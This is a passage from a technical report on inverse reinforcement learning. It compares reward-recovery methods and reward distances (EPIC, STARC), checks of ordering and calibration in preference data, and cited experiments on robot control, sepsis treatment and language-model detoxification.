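| Active choice, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Min-max loss, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward and replanning did worse than copying the expert's policy, so a recovered reward does not always transfer better than a cloned policy. GAIL's poor results are consistent with the earlier point that its discriminator stops carrying information about the reward once the learner matches the expert. The other reward-learning methods in the table all use the min-max loss, so differences in their results come from the choice of data.

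The version without an initial cycle did best, although Villin and colleagues' guarantee requires the cycle. They prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from weights that none of the training environments reveals, and more demonstrations from those environments can't reduce it. The experts in these tests followed the softmax model exactly, at a temperature the learner knew.

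An older experiment by Zeng and colleagues found a similar split between imitation and transfer in simulated robots. Their comparison included IQ-Learn, which fits the expert's soft action values and works out a reward from them. On a four-legged robot called Ant, IQ-Learn scored 4,363 and the expert scored 5,926. Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce IQ-Learn's score, so they used the figure from its developers. They then recovered rewards from one version of Ant and used them to train another with disabled legs.

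| Source of the reward | Score on the disabled robot |
|---|---|
| True reward | 320 |
| Zeng and colleagues' likelihood method | 188 |
| f-IRL | 156 |
| AIRL | 130 |
| IQ-Learn | −1 |

IQ-Learn's reward was useless on the disabled robot, even though the method had imitated the expert fairly well on the standard one. The loss may not be the only reason, because the likelihood method and f-IRL, unlike IQ-Learn, restricted the reward to depend only on the state.

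### Refitting with other settings

An analyst can check how much a conclusion depends on the method by refitting the reward with a different loss, margin or temperature and listing what changes. The table lists these changes for the 70/10/20 driver, as calculated for this report.

| Loss | Main road | Tunnel | Best route if A closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, temperature 1 | 1.25 | −0.69 | C |
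| Likelihood, temperature 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.35 | C |
| Squared | 0.50 | −0.10 | C |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 0 | B and C tie |

The size of the weights changes in every row, but the preference for C over B is more stable. Three of the refits show it, none reverses it, and the driver did take C twice as often as B. For the driver who always takes A, however, the tunnel's weight depends on the margin, so an analyst should report that driver's view of the tunnel as unknown.

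Refits can agree and still mislead, because they may all miss a reward that fits equally well, such as (1, 0.5) for the constant driver. A more thorough check looks for the most extreme rewards that fit. If each weight lies between −1 and 1, the driver's choice of A requires only that w₁ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≥ w₂. Two small linear programmes then find the maximum and minimum of B's advantage over C under these conditions, which are 1 and −1. The data therefore don't determine whether B or C has the higher reward.

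Refitting also can't reveal an error that all the fits share. If the driver takes route A to stop at a café that the records omit, every loss will yield too high a reward for the main road.

### Distances between rewards

Comparing weights directly exaggerates some differences, because shaping and rescaling can change a reward without changing any choice. EPIC and STARC are distances designed to ignore such changes. Gleave and colleagues, who introduced EPIC in 2021, first convert each reward to a standard form:

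C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action and S and S′ are random states, all drawn from distributions that the analyst fixes in advance. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The second term subtracts γΦ(s′), the third adds Φ(s), and the leftover averages cancel, so C(R) doesn't change. The distance is then

EPIC(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ)/2),

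where ρ is the correlation between C(R₁) and C(R₂) over a chosen distribution of transitions. It runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying a reward by a positive number has no effect on it.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it can't ignore redistribution over successor states. In the earlier parking example, it treats rewards with the same average of 2 as different. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced STARC in 2024 as a family of distances that ignore redistribution as well. One member starts from

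c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ now follows the real transition probabilities and V is the value of each state under a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. The distance is

STARC(R₁, R₂) = ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖,

with c(R) left at zero if its length is zero. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues prove that distances in this family bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so two rewards a small distance apart can't lead to very different results in the environment used for the calculation.

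For a single choice with a random reference policy, c(R) is each option's reward minus the average. The table gives both distances for the three routes. For STARC, length is the sum of absolute values, so the distance ranges from 0 to 2 (calculated for this report).

| Pair of weights | EPIC | STARC | Best routes if A closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | B and C tie under both |
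| (1, 0) and (1, −1) | 0.26 | 0.5 | B and C tie; C |
| (1, −1) and (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | C; B |

Every reward in the table makes A the best route, but the distances still distinguish rewards that rank B and C differently. The distances have to be recalculated when the available options change. With only B and C available, the STARC distance between (1, −1) and (1, 0.5) rises to 2, the maximum, because the two rewards rank the options in opposite orders.

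Researchers can measure a recovered reward's distance to the true reward only in simulations, where they chose the true reward. In real applications, the analyst can use the same distance measures to compare refits with one another.

An unadjusted reward error can be a poor guide to performance. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from treatment decisions in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 actions, then planned for patients who responded differently. They compared a method that recovers the reward before planning with two that do both jointly. The table shows results with 2,500 expert episodes, averaged over 10 datasets and 10 training runs on each.

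| Method | Squared reward error | Squared value error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward first, then plan | 5.63 | 83.4 | 0.171 |
| Joint | 4.76 | 6.74 | 0.168 |
| Joint, as a correction to the two-step answer | 18.62 | 6.42 | 0.168 |

If the purpose is to choose treatments, regret is the measure to compare. The correction method had more than three times the reward error of the two-step method but slightly lower regret. Hao and colleagues trace the large error to the no-treatment action, whose estimated value is the baseline for every other reward in the same state. The joint methods reduced the value error by more than 90 per cent but regret by only about 2 per cent.

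### Ordering and calibration in preference data

With pairwise preferences, an analyst can hold out some comparisons and use them to test the reward's ordering and calibration. Ordering is measured by the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response has the higher reward. To test calibration, the analyst turns each reward gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, groups comparisons with similar probabilities, and checks them against the raters' choices. In a group where the model gives one response a 75 per cent chance of being preferred, raters should have chosen that response about 75 per cent of the time.

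A reward can pass either test and fail the other. Multiplying the earlier responses' true rewards of 0.81, 0.41 and 0 by five leaves their order, and therefore the ordering score, unchanged. But the predicted share of raters who prefer the first response to the second rises from 60 to 88 per cent, while the actual share stays at 60. The average logistic loss rises from 0.65 to 1.04 (calculated here). Conversely, a constant reward predicts 50 per cent for every pair. If the responses appear in random order, this prediction is perfectly calibrated, but the reward cannot rank the responses.

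Calibration matters when the size of reward gaps affects behaviour, as it does in training with a KL penalty. A hinge reward's gaps are not meant to be log-odds, so the analyst should first fit a single scaling factor on separate comparisons. If calibration is still poor, the gaps are wrong relative to one another. Neither test covers responses unlike those in the dataset, and a newly trained policy may well produce such responses.

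An experiment on language models shows how ordering can improve while the reward itself gets worse. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' output. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of completions, one from before training and one from after, and treated the later one as preferred. They fitted a hinge loss with a margin of 0.8 and a likelihood loss with a temperature of 1.

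Their own method, failure-aware IRL, adds a second component to the reward, trained only on "failures", which are pairs that the current reward misorders or nearly ties. The method requires a larger margin or uses a lower temperature on these pairs. Another version also uses the classifier's true labels to identify failures. The table gives results for Pythia-410M, a small language model. AUC is the probability that a random non-toxic text scores above a random toxic one, and F1 measures how well the reward classifies texts once a threshold is set.

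| Method | F1 | AUC | STARC distance to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Likelihood | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Hinge, failures from true labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Likelihood, failures from true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Hinge, failures from small gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Likelihood, failures from small gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

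The plain hinge and likelihood losses performed similarly, and which one did better depended on the measure. Finding failures from small gaps gave the best F1 scores but moved the reward further from the true one. Patel and colleagues write that this version has the lowest STARC error, but their table contradicts this. Only the versions with true labels brought the reward closer to the true one, and an analyst inferring an unknown reward will not have such labels.

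Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, and infer that the recovered reward becomes less ambiguous. But the smaller set may exclude the true reward. If two texts are almost equally toxic, the true reward gives them nearly equal scores, so it can't satisfy a constraint that requires a large margin between them. The STARC distances varied more between runs with failure-aware IRL than with the plain losses.

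In a test closer to practical use, the researchers retrained a model with the recovered rewards. It produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time with a failure-aware reward, 9 per cent with a standard one and 4 per cent with the original classifier. This supports using failure-aware rewards for detoxification, though the STARC results give less reason to trust them as a description of what the first model learned.
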